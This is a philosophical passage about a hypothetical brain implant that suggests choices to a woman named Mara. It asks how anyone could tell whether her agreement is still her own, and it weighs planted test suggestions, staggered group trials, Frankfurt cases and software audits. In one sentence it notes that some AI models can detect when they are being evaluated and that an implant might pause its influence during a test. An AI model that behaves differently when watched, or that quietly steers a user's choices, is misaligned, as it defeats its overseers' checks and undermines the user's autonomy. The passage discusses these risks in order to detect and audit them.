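Mara may still be deciding if the implant only predicts her well. A good assistant also learns what an employer wants, and the employer still decides. If Mara agrees to the suggestions without thinking about them, she has delegated her choices, but she can take them back as long as she would notice a bad one. If the implant stimulates her brain so that each suggestion feels right, the device produces her agreement and she has stopped deciding. All these cases look the same from the outside, and perhaps to Mara herself.

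One test would be to mix in suggestions that she would have refused before she got the implant. Her approval still means something if she turns down 90 out of 100 of these, but very little if she accepts 95. But people's values change for good reasons over five years, so some of those acceptances might be sincere. A sophisticated implant might also detect the test and stop influencing her until it ended, as some AI models can detect when they are being evaluated.

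Comparing groups would get around the first problem. Researchers could give the implant to half of the volunteers now and to the rest in two years. If the first half drifted towards the manufacturer's products or a particular political party and the second half didn't, the implant would be the likely cause. This would reveal an influence on the group, but it wouldn't show which of Mara's choices were her own.

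In a version of a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the implant would step in only if Mara were about to refuse, and she never is. Frankfurt would say that she makes every choice herself and is responsible for it, even though she couldn't have done otherwise. But she has lost the power to change course, and somebody would have to examine the implant's software to find out, because her behaviour wouldn't reveal it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends that manufacturers log every change to that software and let independent auditors inspect it. An audit could find a hidden instruction to override her, but it would be much less useful if the implant had changed her mind only by making suggestions, because each one might look like good advice.
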